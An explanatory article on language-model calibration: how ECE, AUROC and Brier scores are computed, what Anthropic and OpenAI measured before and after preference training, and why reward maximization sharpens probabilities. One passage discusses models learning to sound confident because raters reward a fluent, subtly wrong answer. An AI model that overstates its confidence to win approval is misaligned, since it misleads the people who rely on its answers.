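# Calibration Loss from Preference Training: What Frontier AI Developers Have Measured and Done About It

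## What calibration means for a language model and how it is measured

A language model produces text by assigning probabilities to what might come next. A model is well calibrated when its confidence matches how often it is right. Calibration matters because people and software act on a model's answers, and a wrong answer is much harder to catch when the model gives it with 99% confidence than with 55%. Anthropic in 2022 and OpenAI in 2023 reported that preference training, which pushes a model toward answers people like, had made their own models less well calibrated.

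*Understanding Model Calibration* (Pavlovic, 2025) illustrates calibration with weather forecasting. If a forecaster announces a 70% chance of rain on many days, it should rain on about 70% of them. A single dry day doesn't show that the forecaster is poorly calibrated, since about three in ten should be dry. Calibration is therefore a property of a set of forecasts. *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* (Guo, Pleiss and colleagues, 2017) defines it formally as the condition that, for every value p between 0 and 1, an answer given with confidence p has probability p of being correct.

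A language model's calibration is most straightforward to measure with multiple-choice questions. The tester shows the model a question, four options labelled A to D, and the word "Answer:". The model then assigns a probability to every possible next token (a word or piece of a word). If it puts 80% on B, 10% on C and 5% each on A and D, its answer is B and its confidence is 80%. If the model is calibrated, about 80% of the answers it gives with about 80% confidence are right, and the same match holds at every other confidence level.

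Answering with a letter lets the model put all its probability for an answer on one token. If it had to write the answer out, that probability would be split between wordings such as "Washington" and "George Washington, the first US president", and neither probability alone would be its confidence that Washington is correct. Kadavath, Conerly and colleagues (2022) give this reason for showing the options before the model chooses in *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know*.

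### Expected calibration error

A finite test rarely contains many answers at exactly 83% confidence, so researchers sort answers into bins of similar confidence and compare each bin's average confidence with its accuracy. Expected calibration error (ECE) is the average of those gaps, with each bin weighted by its share of the answers:

ECE = sum over bins b of [n(b) / N] × |accuracy(b) − confidence(b)|

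Here n(b) is the number of answers in the bin and N is the number in the whole test. For example, a model might give 200 answers, 100 at 90% confidence and 100 at 60%.

| Confidence | Answers | Right | Accuracy | Gap | Share of answers | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 100 | 70 | 70% | 0.20 | 0.5 | 0.10 |
| 60% | 100 | 60 | 60% | 0.00 | 0.5 | 0.00 |

The ECE is 0.10, meaning that confidence differed from accuracy by ten percentage points on average. ECE doesn't show whether a model is overconfident or underconfident. This model is overconfident, but one that was right 70% of the time at 50% confidence would add a gap of the same size. To see the direction, researchers plot accuracy against confidence in a reliability diagram, where a calibrated model lies on the diagonal and an overconfident one falls below it.

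ECE also depends on where the analyst draws the bins. Suppose a model gives 100 answers at 95% confidence and gets 85 right, then gives 100 answers at 85% confidence and gets 95 right. With ten bins of equal width, the two groups fall into different bins, each with a gap of 0.10, so the ECE is 0.10. With five bins, they share a bin where average confidence and accuracy are both 90%, so the ECE is zero. Nixon, Dusenberry and colleagues (2019) warn of this cancellation in *Measuring Calibration in Deep Learning*, and of the opposite problem, that narrow bins hold too few answers to estimate accuracy. A bin with a single answer at 80% confidence shows a gap of at least 0.20 whether the answer is right or wrong, even if the model is perfectly calibrated.

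There is no agreed way to choose the bins. Guo and colleagues use bins of equal width, Kadavath and colleagues use ten bins with an equal number of predictions in each, and *A Novel Framework for Uncertainty Quantification via Proper Scores* (2025) concludes that no default is best for every setting. In *Beyond 0–100*, Dai and Wang (2026) computed the ECE of one model's answers both ways and got 0.115 with equal-width bins and 0.078 with equal-count bins. A difference of 0.03 or 0.04 between the ECEs in two publications may therefore come from the binning alone.

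The analyst must also decide which predictions to count. Suppose a model answers four-option multiple-choice questions, putting 90% on its first choice and splitting the other 10% evenly among the remaining three. The first choice is right 70% of the time and each of the others 10%. If only the first choice counts, the ECE is 0.20. If all four count, the ECE is the average of one gap of 0.20 and three of about 0.07, which is 0.10. Kadavath and colleagues count only the first choice, which they take to be the convention, and note that this gives the larger figure. Nixon and colleagues prefer to count all the predictions because a physician, for example, may care a great deal about the second most likely disease.

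### Accuracy, discrimination and the Brier score

A model can be calibrated without being accurate or informative. The model in the table got 130 of 200 questions right, or 65%. If it gave 65% confidence for every answer, its ECE would be zero, but its confidences would not distinguish right answers from wrong ones. *Improved Confidence Estimates for Black-Box Large Language Models* (2026) makes the same point about any predictor that always outputs the base rate.

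The flat 65% lacks discrimination, the degree to which confidence separates right answers from wrong ones. The usual measure is AUROC (the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve), which equals the probability that a randomly chosen right answer has higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one, with ties counting half. An AUROC of 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect separation. The flat 65% scores 0.5, and the original model scores only slightly better, at about 0.55.

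AUROC uses only the ranking of the confidences, so a model can score perfectly even when its confidences are far from its actual accuracy. A model that gives 99% to every right answer and 98% to every wrong one has an AUROC of 1, but if half its answers are wrong, its ECE is close to 0.5. A tester can correct such confidences by checking how often past answers at each confidence level were right, but this only works if the ranking is good.

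The Brier score combines the two qualities. It is the average squared difference between the model's confidence in each answer and the outcome, counted as 1 if the answer was right and 0 if it was wrong, so lower is better. The model in the table scores 0.245. Correcting its 90% to 70% lowers the score to 0.225, while the flat 65% scores 0.2275. The miscalibrated original therefore scores worst, and the corrected model scores better than the flat guess even though both have an ECE of zero.

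The Brier score is a proper scoring rule, meaning that a model minimizes its expected score by reporting the true probability that its answer is right. This matters when developers use scores as training signals. If an answer has a true probability q of being right and the model gives confidence p, the expected score is (p − q)² + q(1 − q). The second term doesn't depend on p, and the first is zero only when p equals q.

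### How developers train a model

Training begins with pretraining, in which a developer runs a neural network over a very large collection of text and adjusts it to put more probability on the token that actually comes next. The result is a base model, which Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, describe as an approximation to the distribution of text it was trained on. Because a base model continues text, it may well follow a bare question with more questions, as in an exam paper.

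Instruction tuning usually comes next. The developer collects requests paired with good answers, written by people or another model, and trains the base model to predict those answers token by token. The objective is the same as in pretraining, but the examples are far fewer and more uniform, and the model learns from them to reply to requests.

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) uses human judgments of answers instead of example answers. Annotators compare two or more answers to the same request and mark the one they prefer. The developer trains a second network, the reward model, to predict these choices, so that it can score any answer to any request. The language model then writes answers, the reward model scores them, and the training algorithm makes high-scoring answers more probable. *On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* (2025) points out that the scores carry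 the annotators' biases. RLHF is the main form of preference training. Another form, direct preference optimization, trains on the annotators' choices without a separate reward model. "Post-training" covers everything after pretraining, including instruction tuning.

All of these stages can change how sharply a model concentrates its probability, and temperature is the standard tool for adjusting that sharpness afterwards. A model first computes a raw score for each option, then converts the scores to probabilities that sum to one. Temperature scaling divides the raw scores by the temperature, T, before the conversion, which has the same effect as raising each probability to the power 1/T and rescaling. At a temperature of 2, the earlier distribution of 80%, 10%, 5% and 5% flattens to about 54%, 19%, 13% and 13%. At 0.5, it sharpens to about 98%, 1.5%, 0.4% and 0.4%. B remains the top answer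 at both temperatures, so accuracy does not change.

Guo and colleagues turned this into a repair method called temperature scaling, which fits one value of T on a held-out set of questions and applies it to all others. If this is enough to bring confidence back into line with accuracy, the model's probabilities were mostly too sharp or too flat but still informative. Researchers often say that temperature scaling leaves AUROC unchanged, including Kumaran, Daw and colleagues (2026) in *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior*. This is exactly true with two answer options but only approximately true with four, because changing the temperature can reorder questions by confidence. A question with probabilities of 50%, 50%, 0% and 0% has a top confidence of 50% at every temperature, while one with 46%, 18%, 18% and 18% rises from 46% to about 69% at a temperature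 of 0.5.

### Where to read a model's confidence

So far "confidence" has meant the probability a model assigns to an answer letter. *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation* (Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense, 2026) distinguishes this probability from the confidence a model puts into words and from behavior such as refusing to answer, and asks evaluators to specify which of the three they tested.

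Token probabilities can be used to measure a model's confidence without asking the model to state it, but many deployed models do not expose them. The probability of a longer answer is the product of the probabilities of all its tokens, which shrinks as the answer grows, so the analyst has to choose a correction for length. Kadavath and colleagues avoid the length problem by letting the model write an answer freely and then asking it whether the proposed answer is (A) True or (B) False. They use the probability on "A", which they call P(True), as the confidence.

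Stated confidence is a number or phrase that the model writes. Dai and Wang use a typical prompt, which asks for an answer and then an integer from 0 (no confidence at all) to 100 (absolute certainty). This works with any model that can follow the instruction. However, the model generates the number as text, so it need not match the probability the model gave to its answer. Stated numbers also cluster around a few values. Across the six models in Dai and Wang's main experiments, the three most common values made up between 78% and 92% of all responses, which leaves most ECE bins empty and makes the position of the bin edges matter even more.

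When a model abstains, by declining to answer or writing "I don't know", it doesn't state a confidence. Kumaran and colleagues treat abstention as a threshold: the model answers when its confidence is high enough and abstains otherwise. They estimate the threshold by finding the confidence at which a model is equally likely to do either. The abstention rate therefore depends on both the model's confidence and its threshold, and training can change one without the other. The best threshold depends on how answers are graded. Kalai and colleagues observe that when a right answer scores one point and both a wrong answer and "I don't know" score zero, even a guess with a 10% chance of being right has a higher expected score than abstaining. A penalty for wrong answers raises the confidence at which answering is the better choice. Counts of wrong answers and abstentions are not enough to compute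 an ECE, because a model that gets 40 of 100 answers wrong could be perfectly or terribly calibrated, depending on its confidence in each answer.

These readings can disagree for the same model on the same question. In *Reported Confidence in LLMs Tracks Commitment More Than Correctness* (Kumaran, 2026), each model answered a question and rated its confidence, with no hint of a further step. It then saw its own answer and chose either to pass it on to a user or to replace it with "I don't know". Across four models and two sets of multiple-choice questions, token probability separated right answers from wrong ones with an AUROC of 0.62 to 0.80, compared with 0.51 to 0.68 for stated confidence. However, stated confidence was usually much better at predicting whether the model would later abstain.

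Part of that result could be mechanical. If a model abstains whenever its stated confidence is low, stated confidence will predict abstention better than it predicts correctness, even if it is only a noisy estimate of correctness. Kumaran addressed this by removing everything that stated confidence shared with token probability. The remainder still predicted abstention but was nearly useless for predicting correctness. Bunching probably also lowers the AUROC of stated confidence somewhat, since tied values count half, but ties alone would not explain why the same bunched numbers predict abstention so much better than correctness.

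## What Anthropic and OpenAI measured before and after preference training

Anthropic and OpenAI both took their early measurements from the probabilities a model assigns to answer letters. Anthropic published its measurements in July 2022, as a brief experiment in a long study of base models. OpenAI published its own in March 2023, as two plots in its GPT-4 report. Most of the Anthropic study covers models before any preference training, so it gives the fullest picture of the calibration that such training could degrade.

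### Anthropic's base models on multiple-choice questions

Kadavath and colleagues tested four base models with 800 million, 3 billion, 12 billion and 52 billion parameters (the numbers that training adjusts). Anthropic had pretrained each on 850 billion tokens. The questions came from BIG Bench, a collection of tests from many research groups; MMLU, which covers 57 academic and professional subjects; TruthfulQA, whose wrong options include popular misconceptions; LogiQA, which tests logical reasoning; and QuALITY, which tests reading comprehension.

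With lettered options, the largest models were well calibrated on all of these, even LogiQA, which was difficult for language models at the time. Calibration improved with model size in almost every case. It also improved when the prompt included five solved examples drawn at random from the same test. Across the BIG Bench tasks, the team found no noticeable correlation between accuracy and calibration.

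Calibration depended heavily on the question format. It was worse with BIG Bench's default format, which lists the options without letters and requires the model to write out its choice in full. Replacing the last option of each MMLU question with "none of the above" did more harm. The new option was correct wherever the option it replaced had been. Accuracy fell sharply, and the probabilities on the new option were poorly calibrated because even the largest model chose it too rarely. Putting twenty solved examples in the prompt didn't help.

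Kadavath and colleagues explain this by noting that a model facing several concrete options only has to weigh them against each other, so it can be well calibrated without judging whether any one of them is true. To pick "none of the above" at the right rate, it has to judge that every other option is wrong. Good calibration on lettered questions therefore doesn't necessarily show that a model can judge whether an answer is true, and both companies' before-and-after comparisons rely on such questions.

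The models did better when asked about a single proposed answer. For each multiple-choice question, the team took the right option and a random wrong one, and asked separately whether each was (A) True or (B) False. The 52-billion-parameter model was well calibrated here too, except near 0% and 100%, where it was overconfident.

### How well base models judge their own answers

The true-or-false format also works on the model's own answers, which is how the team obtained P(True). They tried it on trivia questions (TriviaQA), the missing last word of a passage (Lambada), arithmetic, school-level word problems (GSM8k) and short Python functions (HumanEval).

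Judging their own answers was harder for models than judging options that people had written. Without solved examples from the same task, P(True) was poorly calibrated and tended to be close to 50%, though it was still noticeably higher for right answers than for wrong ones. Adding solved examples improved calibration more than AUROC. One likely reason for the difficulty is that a model writes answers it already rates as plausible, so its mistakes are the ones it is least able to detect. In support of this, when models judged each other's answers, those from smaller models were easier to classify as right or wrong, whatever the size of the judge.

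P(True) also improved when the prompt showed five of the model's own answers to the question before asking about one of them. The gain was clear on short answers and smaller on code and worked mathematics. Answers with a P(True) above 50% were right much more often than the model's answers overall, and that advantage grew with model size.

The team also tried to estimate a model's uncertainty by sampling 200 answers to each question and measuring how much they varied. On trivia, less variation went with correct answers. On coding problems, this link weakened as models grew, because a larger model often solved the same problem in several correct ways. The method also becomes less reliable if preference training narrows a model's output to a few favored answers, because its answers will then vary little whether or not it knows the right one.

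### Training a model to predict whether it knows

P(True) requires an answer to judge, so the team also wanted an estimate that a model could give from the question alone. They called this P(IK), for "I know". They added an output to the network that produces a single number at the end of the question, then fine-tuned the whole model to make that number accurate.

To make the training labels, the team sampled 30 of the model's own answers to each question at a temperature of 1, which leaves the model's probabilities unaltered, and checked each answer. If 20 were right and 10 wrong, they added 20 copies of the question labeled "I know" and 10 labeled "I don't know" to the training set. The training loss is lowest when the model's output, P(IK), equals the share of right answers, in this case 67%. P(IK) is therefore a forecast of how often this model will answer the question correctly, and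 the training directly rewards calibration.

The team mainly wanted to know whether the forecast would carry over to new kinds of question. They trained one version of the 52-billion-parameter model on trivia alone and another on trivia, arithmetic, Lambada and Python functions. Neither version saw any GSM8k problems in this training. The AUROC here measures how well the forecast separates questions that the model usually gets right from the rest.

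| Test | AUROC, trivia-only training | AUROC, four-task training | Brier, trivia-only training | Brier, four-task training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TriviaQA | 0.864 | 0.873 | 0.151 | 0.145 |
| Arithmetic | 0.928 | 0.987 | 0.194 | 0.042 |
| Lambada | 0.606 | 0.853 | 0.431 | 0.108 |
| Python functions | 0.687 | 0.881 | 0.164 | 0.109 |
| GSM8k | 0.624 | 0.752 | 0.200 | 0.121 |

On trivia, where the training and test questions were of the same kind, P(IK) was very well calibrated. The version trained only on trivia did unevenly on other tasks. On arithmetic, it separated known from unknown questions better than it did on trivia, but its Brier score was worse, so the ranking carried over and the probabilities did not. On Lambada, neither carried over. The model gave low values to nearly every question, and its Brier score of 0.431 was far worse than the 0.25 it would have gotten by answering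 50% every time. Training on all four tasks fixed most of this, though that is a weaker success because three of the four new tests were now part of the training.

On GSM8k, the only real test of transfer for the four-task version, AUROC rose from 0.624 to 0.752 and calibration improved, but the model went from mostly underconfident to overconfident. The Brier scores are less impressive than they look, because the model got most of the problems wrong and forecasting near zero for every problem would also score well.

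A P(IK) score might reflect only how hard a question is for models in general. To check, the team trained two 12-billion-parameter models with different pretraining data to predict P(IK), then compared their scores on trivia questions that only one of them got right. Model A's average P(IK) was 46% on the 650 questions that only it got right and 41% on the 826 that only model B got right. Model B's average was 48% on its own questions and 41% on model A's. The scores therefore contain some information specific to each model, but the difference is only about six percentage points.

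P(IK) also responded to information in the prompt, which the training had not covered. When asked which state's rodeo hall of fame was established in 2013, the largest model had a P(IK) of 18%. This rose to 78% when a Wikipedia article on the Idaho Rodeo Hall of Fame preceded the question. Correct hints for math problems also raised P(IK), and hints that led to a wrong answer raised it by less.

These results are good evidence that large base models hold usable information about their own reliability. However, Kadavath and colleagues ran the self-evaluation experiments only on base models and models fine-tuned for P(IK). They didn't repeat them after RLHF, so the study doesn't show how preference training affects P(True) or P(IK). Among the limitations, they say they expect models fine-tuned for a specific purpose to be less well calibrated, and that some of their methods may not work as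 well on those models.

### Anthropic's models after RLHF

The study has only one experiment on preference training, reported in a short section. The team plotted calibration curves on three evaluations for RLHF models that Anthropic had fine-tuned from the same base models.

Bai, Jones and colleagues (2022), in *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, describe the training method. Crowdworkers held conversations with a model, saw two possible replies at each turn, and chose the more helpful one. In a separate task they tried to provoke harmful replies and chose the more harmful one. In Anthropic's reward model, the difference between two scores sets the predicted probability that people would prefer one reply to the other:

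P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + e^(r(B) − r(A)))

Here r is the reward model's score. Anthropic did the reinforcement learning with proximal policy optimization (PPO), an algorithm that keeps each update small.

One detail of this recipe that bears on calibration is how weakly it held the model near its starting point. The reward included a penalty for drifting from the initial model, equal to 0.001 times the KL divergence, a standard measure of how far one probability distribution is from another. The divergence typically stayed below 100, so the penalty typically stayed below 0.1 points. By the formula above, a 0.1-point advantage raises a response's chance of being preferred from 50% to 52.5%. Bai and colleagues thought the penalty might be unnecessary.

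Anthropic also skipped the usual instruction tuning on example answers. It did use context distillation, which trains a model to behave as though a particular prompt were always present, but Bai and colleagues consider this much closer to prompting than to supervised training. The Anthropic comparison therefore comes close to isolating the effect of reinforcement learning, though it could still include a small effect from the distillation.

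The reward model predicted the crowdworkers' choices with very good calibration when trained on helpfulness data alone, and was slightly underconfident when trained on a mixture of helpfulness and harmlessness data. A language model can therefore be poorly calibrated about facts even when the reward model used to train it is well calibrated about people's preferences.

The RLHF models appeared very badly calibrated. This didn't surprise Kadavath and colleagues, since reinforcement learning tends to concentrate a model's predictions on whatever behavior earns the most reward. They then raised the temperature to 2.5 for all three evaluations, which largely corrected the mismatch between the models' confidence and their accuracy. At that temperature, probabilities of 97%, 1%, 1% and 1% over four options become about 67.5% for the first and 10.8% for each of the others.

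The most informative part of the result is that a single temperature, 2.5, worked on three different evaluations, which suggests that RLHF had mostly exaggerated differences that were already there. If the team chose 2.5 by looking at these same evaluations, the fit is probably slightly better than it would be on new ones, but a single number leaves little room for overfitting. The team also cites a similar earlier finding by Bai and colleagues that RLHF models scored about the same on a test of gender bias as a base model at a lower temperature.

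The evidence is still limited. The team call their work a quick experiment and warn that more intensive reinforcement learning could distort calibration in ways that changing the temperature can't fix. The amount of RLHF their models received is also a poor guide to the amount used in later systems. A person who only chats with the model can't adjust its temperature.

### GPT-4 before and after post-training

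OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) covers a much stronger model and includes two calibration plots from the same subset of MMLU. Both are reliability diagrams that use the model's probabilities on all four answer letters. The pretrained model's plot stays close to the diagonal, with an ECE of 0.007, which means that confidence and accuracy differ by 0.7 percentage points on average. The post-trained model's plot, labeled "ppo", strays well away from the diagonal, with an ECE of 0.074, or 7.4 percentage points.

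The increase is larger than the 0.03 or 0.04 that a different choice of bins can easily produce. Its practical size is harder to judge, because OpenAI doesn't explain in the caption or the accompanying text how it computed the ECE. The plots count all four options. If the ECE does too, it understates the error on the answer the model would give.

How overconfident the post-trained model was depends on whether OpenAI counted all four answer options or only the model's first choice when it calculated the ECE of 0.074. The base model scored 86.4% on the full MMLU with five solved examples. If the post-trained model was about as accurate on the subset and always put 100% on its first choice, its ECE would be 0.068 counting all four options and 0.136 counting only the first choice. The reported 0.074 is very close to 0.068, so if OpenAI counted all four, the post-trained model may have been nearly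 certain of almost every answer. If OpenAI counted only the first choice, the model's confidence was on average about seven points too high, which is a much milder fault. OpenAI probably counted all four, as in the plots, but the published figures aren't enough to confirm this.

A model's ECE can also rise because it gets more questions wrong while its confidence stays the same. OpenAI's exam results make that unlikely here. On the multiple-choice parts of 28 exams and exam sections, the base model averaged 73.7% and the RLHF model averaged 74.0%. Scores on individual exams moved in both directions, often by a few questions. The RLHF model got 23 of 30 right on AP Microeconomics, where the base model got 27, and 8 of 25 on a mathematics competition, where the base model got 5. On the largest exam, a medical one with 1,080 questions, the score fell from 77.9% to 74.7% after RLHF.

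These exams are only indirect evidence about the plots. On the exams, the model wrote out an explanation before choosing a letter, while the plots use the probabilities the model gave each letter. OpenAI also gives no accuracy for the MMLU subset. It may have had to work to keep the exam averages equal, since it wrote in *GPT-4*, the post announcing the model, that RLHF does not improve exam performance and degrades it "without active effort".

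Preference training improved scores on TruthfulQA. The GPT-4 base model was only slightly better than GPT-3.5 at picking the true statement, but after RLHF it was far better, rejecting, for example, the saying that you can't teach an old dog new tricks. OpenAI notes that it did not check whether TruthfulQA questions were in the post-training data, so some of the gain could be memorization. However, Bai and colleagues had already seen TruthfulQA scores rise after RLHF in Anthropic's larger models, with gains that grew with model size. The same kind of training can therefore make a model choose true answers more often while making the probabilities it assigns to them less reliable.

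OpenAI plotted calibration only before and after post-training, so its results can't separate the effect of instruction tuning from that of reinforcement learning. In its announcement, OpenAI attributed the loss to "our current post-training process". It said this process included RLHF, an additional reward for safe behavior from GPT-4 classifiers, and extra supervised examples, but it withheld the details of its training method, along with the model's size and data.

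Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense cite the GPT-4 report for the claim that instruction tuning and RLHF hurt calibration even when accuracy improves, but the report supports only a claim about their combined effect in one model, whose exam accuracy barely changed. They also attribute part of the problem to the conversational format, citing evidence that instruction-tuned models are more confident in an answer when it appears as their own output than when a user supplies it. OpenAI's plots can't be used to test this, because the published description doesn't include the prompt format.

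OpenAI's measurement covers only one model on part of one benchmark, MMLU. Any model that makes mistakes will look badly calibrated on some set of questions, such as a set made up only of its confident errors, so an ECE on MMLU doesn't carry over to other material. Anthropic tested more broadly. It found good calibration in base models across a wide range of tests, and a loss of calibration after RLHF on three tests.

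### The dispute over how to read the plots

As soon as GPT-4 came out, readers argued about the calibration result in a thread titled *GPT-4* on LessWrong, a forum where many people who work on AI safety post. One called the result weird and concerning. Another thought it was a bad sign for alignment, arguing that any reasonable alignment method should preserve or improve calibration. A third replied that the result was not new, since people had already noticed that fine-tuning narrows a model's outputs to a small set, an effect known as mode collapse.

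According to the caption, the horizontal axis of OpenAI's plot is the probability the model assigned to each answer letter. Some of the alarm came from misreading this. One commenter assumed that OpenAI had asked the model for an answer and then asked how likely it was to be right, which would mean the post-trained model was exaggerating its confidence in words, perhaps because it had learned that raters reward a confident tone.

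The exaggeration theory has some support for written answers. In one test comparison, Bai and colleagues' reward model strongly preferred a fluent but subtly wrong account of US presidential elections to an answer that admitted ignorance. The model's three most confident mistakes on that test were all of this kind. But a rater who sees only the letter "B" can't tell whether the model gave it a probability of 55% or 99%, so persuasion is a poor explanation for a change in letter probabilities.

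Another argument in the *GPT-4* thread was that a helpful model should put nearly all its probability on one answer letter. Suppose a model's evidence gives A an 80% chance of being right and B a 20% chance. A user wants it to answer A every time, or better still "probably A", rather than B one time in five. On this view, a base model's probabilities describe which answer is likely to be right, while an RLHF model's describe what it is going to say, so the plots compare two different quantities. A worse score after RLHF then doesn't necessarily mean that the model has lost information about how likely each answer is.

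Anthropic's temperature result fits this account well. The sharpening that a temperature of 2.5 reverses would turn probabilities of 80% and 20% into about 97% and 3%. The model would answer A almost every time, but an analyst could still recover the original probabilities by applying that temperature.

The shape of OpenAI's post-trained plot is at least compatible with the same explanation. Its points lie closer to the diagonal between about 10% and 40% than between 60% and 90%, but with four options, some imbalance is expected even if training sharpened everything evenly. Suppose the right probabilities are 50% for one option and about 17% for each of the others. Sharpening at a temperature of 0.5 changes these to 75% and about 8%, so the first option is 25 points too high and each of the others is only about 8 points too low.

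Even if this account is right, the loss matters to anyone who relies on the probabilities. For example, a program might send a model's answers to a person for checking when their probability is below 90%. It would send the base model's 80% answer but not the RLHF model's 97% answer, although both are equally likely to be wrong. Refitting the temperature would fix this for multiple-choice questions if the sharpening is as uniform as in Anthropic's models.

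The commenter who made the 80% argument also predicted that asking a model how sure it is would probably work worse than reading a base model's probabilities. The commenter expected an RLHF model to do about as well as the base model at stating its confidence, or modestly better if its training was careful. OpenAI's plots contain no stated confidences, so they can't confirm or refute either prediction.

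Anthropic had redrawn its post-trained model's calibration plot at a higher temperature eight months earlier, but OpenAI published no such plot. It would have directly tested whether preference training mostly sharpens a model's probabilities and leaves the information in them intact. In March 2023, the evidence that it does came from three evaluations of Anthropic's older and weaker models.

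## Why next-token training favors calibration and preference training does not

Pretraining scores a model on the probability it gave to text that somebody wrote, so the model scores best by matching the frequencies in that text. Preference training scores the answers the model itself produces, so the model scores best by always giving whichever answer scores highest. This difference explains why Anthropic and OpenAI saw calibration get worse after preference training. Whether adjusting a single temperature can restore calibration depends on what the reward favors.

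### Why log loss favors calibration

In pretraining, the model's loss on each token is the negative logarithm of the probability it gave to the token that came next. Suppose one kind of question comes up many times in the training text, and the text answers A in a fraction q of cases and B in the rest. If the model gives A probability p, its expected loss is

L(p) = −q log p − (1 − q) log(1 − p)

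The slope of this curve is −q/p + (1 − q)/(1 − p), which is zero only when p equals q. For q = 0.7, the loss is 0.61 at p = 0.7, 0.69 at p = 0.5, 0.76 at p = 0.9 and 1.39 at p = 0.99, so a model that is wrong 30% of the time has a high loss if it is nearly certain. Because the loss is lowest when p equals q, log loss is a proper scoring rule, like the Brier score.

Here q is the frequency in the text, which may differ from the truth. If 70% of the text on some subject repeats a misconception, a model minimizes its loss by giving the misconception a probability of 70%. A real model also can't set p separately for every question, because it has a limited number of parameters and has never seen most of the questions people ask it. So we need a further reason to expect real models to come close to p = q.

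Kalai and colleagues, at OpenAI and Georgia Tech, offer a simple one. Take all the texts to which a model gives more than some threshold probability, and call this group A. Suppose the model puts 30% of its total probability on A, but only 20% of real text belongs to it. Scaling down the probability of everything in A, and rescaling the rest so that the total stays at one, would then lower the loss. In general, the slope of the loss with respect to this scaling has size

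δ = |p̂(A) − p(A)|

where p̂(A) is the model's total probability for the group and p(A) is the group's share of real text. If training has reached a point where small adjustments no longer help, δ must be close to zero.

The argument assumes that the model is flexible enough to make the adjustment. It also establishes only a weak form of calibration, because δ compares totals at a single threshold, while ECE compares confidence with accuracy at every confidence level. For example, a model that gave every text the same probability would have a δ of zero.

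### When base models are calibrated about meanings

*Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts* (Nakkiran, Bradley and colleagues, 2025) extends this argument to written answers, where a model can phrase the same answer in many ways. The researchers sample 50 answers to a question at temperature 1 and group them by meaning, using another language model where simple text matching isn't enough. The model's confidence is the share of answers in the largest group. If 35 of the 50 answers mean Paris, the model is 70% confident in Paris, and it counts as right if Paris is the correct answer.

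The theory has three steps, and only one has a full proof. Nakkiran and colleagues at Apple prove that a model is perfectly calibrated in this sense exactly when no adjustment of a certain kind would lower its log loss. One such adjustment is to make every answer in the largest group a little less likely whenever that group has a 70% share. If answers with 70% confidence are right only 60% of the time, this adjustment lowers the loss, so the model can't have reached its minimum.

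They then assume that pretraining makes all the easy improvements of this kind. The argument therefore depends on which improvements are easy. To make "Paris" less likely as a final answer, a model has to change its probabilities from the first token onwards, so it needs some estimate of what its answer will be before it writes anything. Nakkiran and colleagues prove that a small addition to the network could make the adjustment if the network already computes these estimates, but they don't prove that training would produce that addition.

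The theory therefore predicts good calibration in base models that can estimate, from the question alone, how often they would give each possible answer. More than 650 experiments support this prediction. They tested Qwen, Gemma, Mistral and Llama models with 0.5 billion to 72 billion parameters on two sets of mathematics problems and two of factual questions. Nearly all the base models were well calibrated when they answered in a word or a sentence. Model size made no clear difference to their calibration, whereas Kadavath and colleagues had found that larger models were better calibrated on multiple-choice questions with lettered options.

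Base models, which had no preference training, lost this calibration on mathematics and became underconfident when they wrote out their reasoning first. On GSM8K, the most common of the 50 final answers was almost always right but often accounted for far fewer than all 50. This fits the theory, because a model that has to work through a problem can't predict its conclusion in advance.

To test that explanation, the researchers trained small add-ons to Qwen2.5 base models to predict, directly from a GSM8K question, which answers the original model would give. They tested five model sizes and three answer styles. Calibration was worst where the add-on predicted poorly, mostly when the model reasoned before answering. This is a correlation across fifteen points from one model family, but the results could easily have contradicted the explanation.

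The theory applies only to questions that resemble the pretraining text. Nakkiran and colleagues would expect different behavior on TruthfulQA, whose questions involve popular misconceptions. But Kadavath and colleagues found Anthropic's largest base models well calibrated on TruthfulQA with lettered options. This doesn't contradict the theory, which predicts calibration under certain conditions but doesn't rule it out elsewhere.

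### What a reward for good answers favors

Now suppose that a model answers A with probability p, that A is right with probability q, and that it earns one point for a right answer and nothing for a wrong one. Its expected reward is

pq + (1 − p)(1 − q) = (1 − q) + p(2q − 1)

This is a straight line in p. With q = 0.7, it rises from 0.30 at p = 0 to 0.70 at p = 1, and the calibrated choice of p = 0.7 gives only 0.58. Whenever q is above one half, the best choice is p = 1. A model trained to this optimum answers A every time, whether A has a 51% or a 99% chance of being right, so its probabilities no longer distinguish the two cases.

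The same holds for a reward based on preferences. *On the Algorithmic Bias of Aligning Large Language Models with RLHF* (Xiao, Li and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of two answers, one of which 51% of annotators prefer. Even a perfectly accurate reward model scores that answer slightly higher, and a model that maximizes the score alone will always choose that answer. *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference* (Korbak and Perez, 2022) calls this distribution collapse.

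Developers usually limit the effect by penalizing the model for moving away from its starting point. With a penalty of β times the KL divergence, training looks for the probabilities π(y) over possible answers y that maximize

Σ π(y) r(y) − β Σ π(y) log[π(y) / π₀(y)]

where r(y) is the reward and π₀(y) is the probability that the starting model gave to y. The probabilities must sum to one, which brings in a multiplier λ. Setting the derivative for each answer to zero gives

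r(y) − β log[π(y) / π₀(y)] − β − λ = 0

and solving for π(y) gives

π(y) = π₀(y) × exp(r(y) / β) / Z

where Z is whatever number makes the probabilities sum to one. The new probability is the old one multiplied by an exponential function of the reward. For two answers, training multiplies the odds of A over B by exp((r(A) − r(B)) / β). A large β leaves the starting model almost unchanged, and as β approaches zero, all the probability moves to the answer with the highest reward.

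Korbak and Perez point out that this has the form of a Bayesian update, with the starting model as the prior and the reward as the evidence. This view also suggests how an accurate reward model can produce overconfidence. Suppose the starting model gives A 60% and B 40%, and 60% of annotators prefer A because they find the same considerations persuasive. An accurate reward model then scores A higher than B by log 1.5, so with β = 1 the odds of A rise from 1.5 to 1.5 × 1.5 = 2.25, a probability of 69%. Such an update is sound only when the evidence is new, but here the same evidence is counted twice.

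The formula depends on two assumptions, which Xiao and colleagues call working hypotheses: that the model can represent any set of probabilities, and that training finds the true optimum. In practice, training often stops before reaching that optimum. *Conditioning Predictive Models* (2023) reports that an explicit KL penalty often changes little compared with stopping once the model has moved a certain distance.

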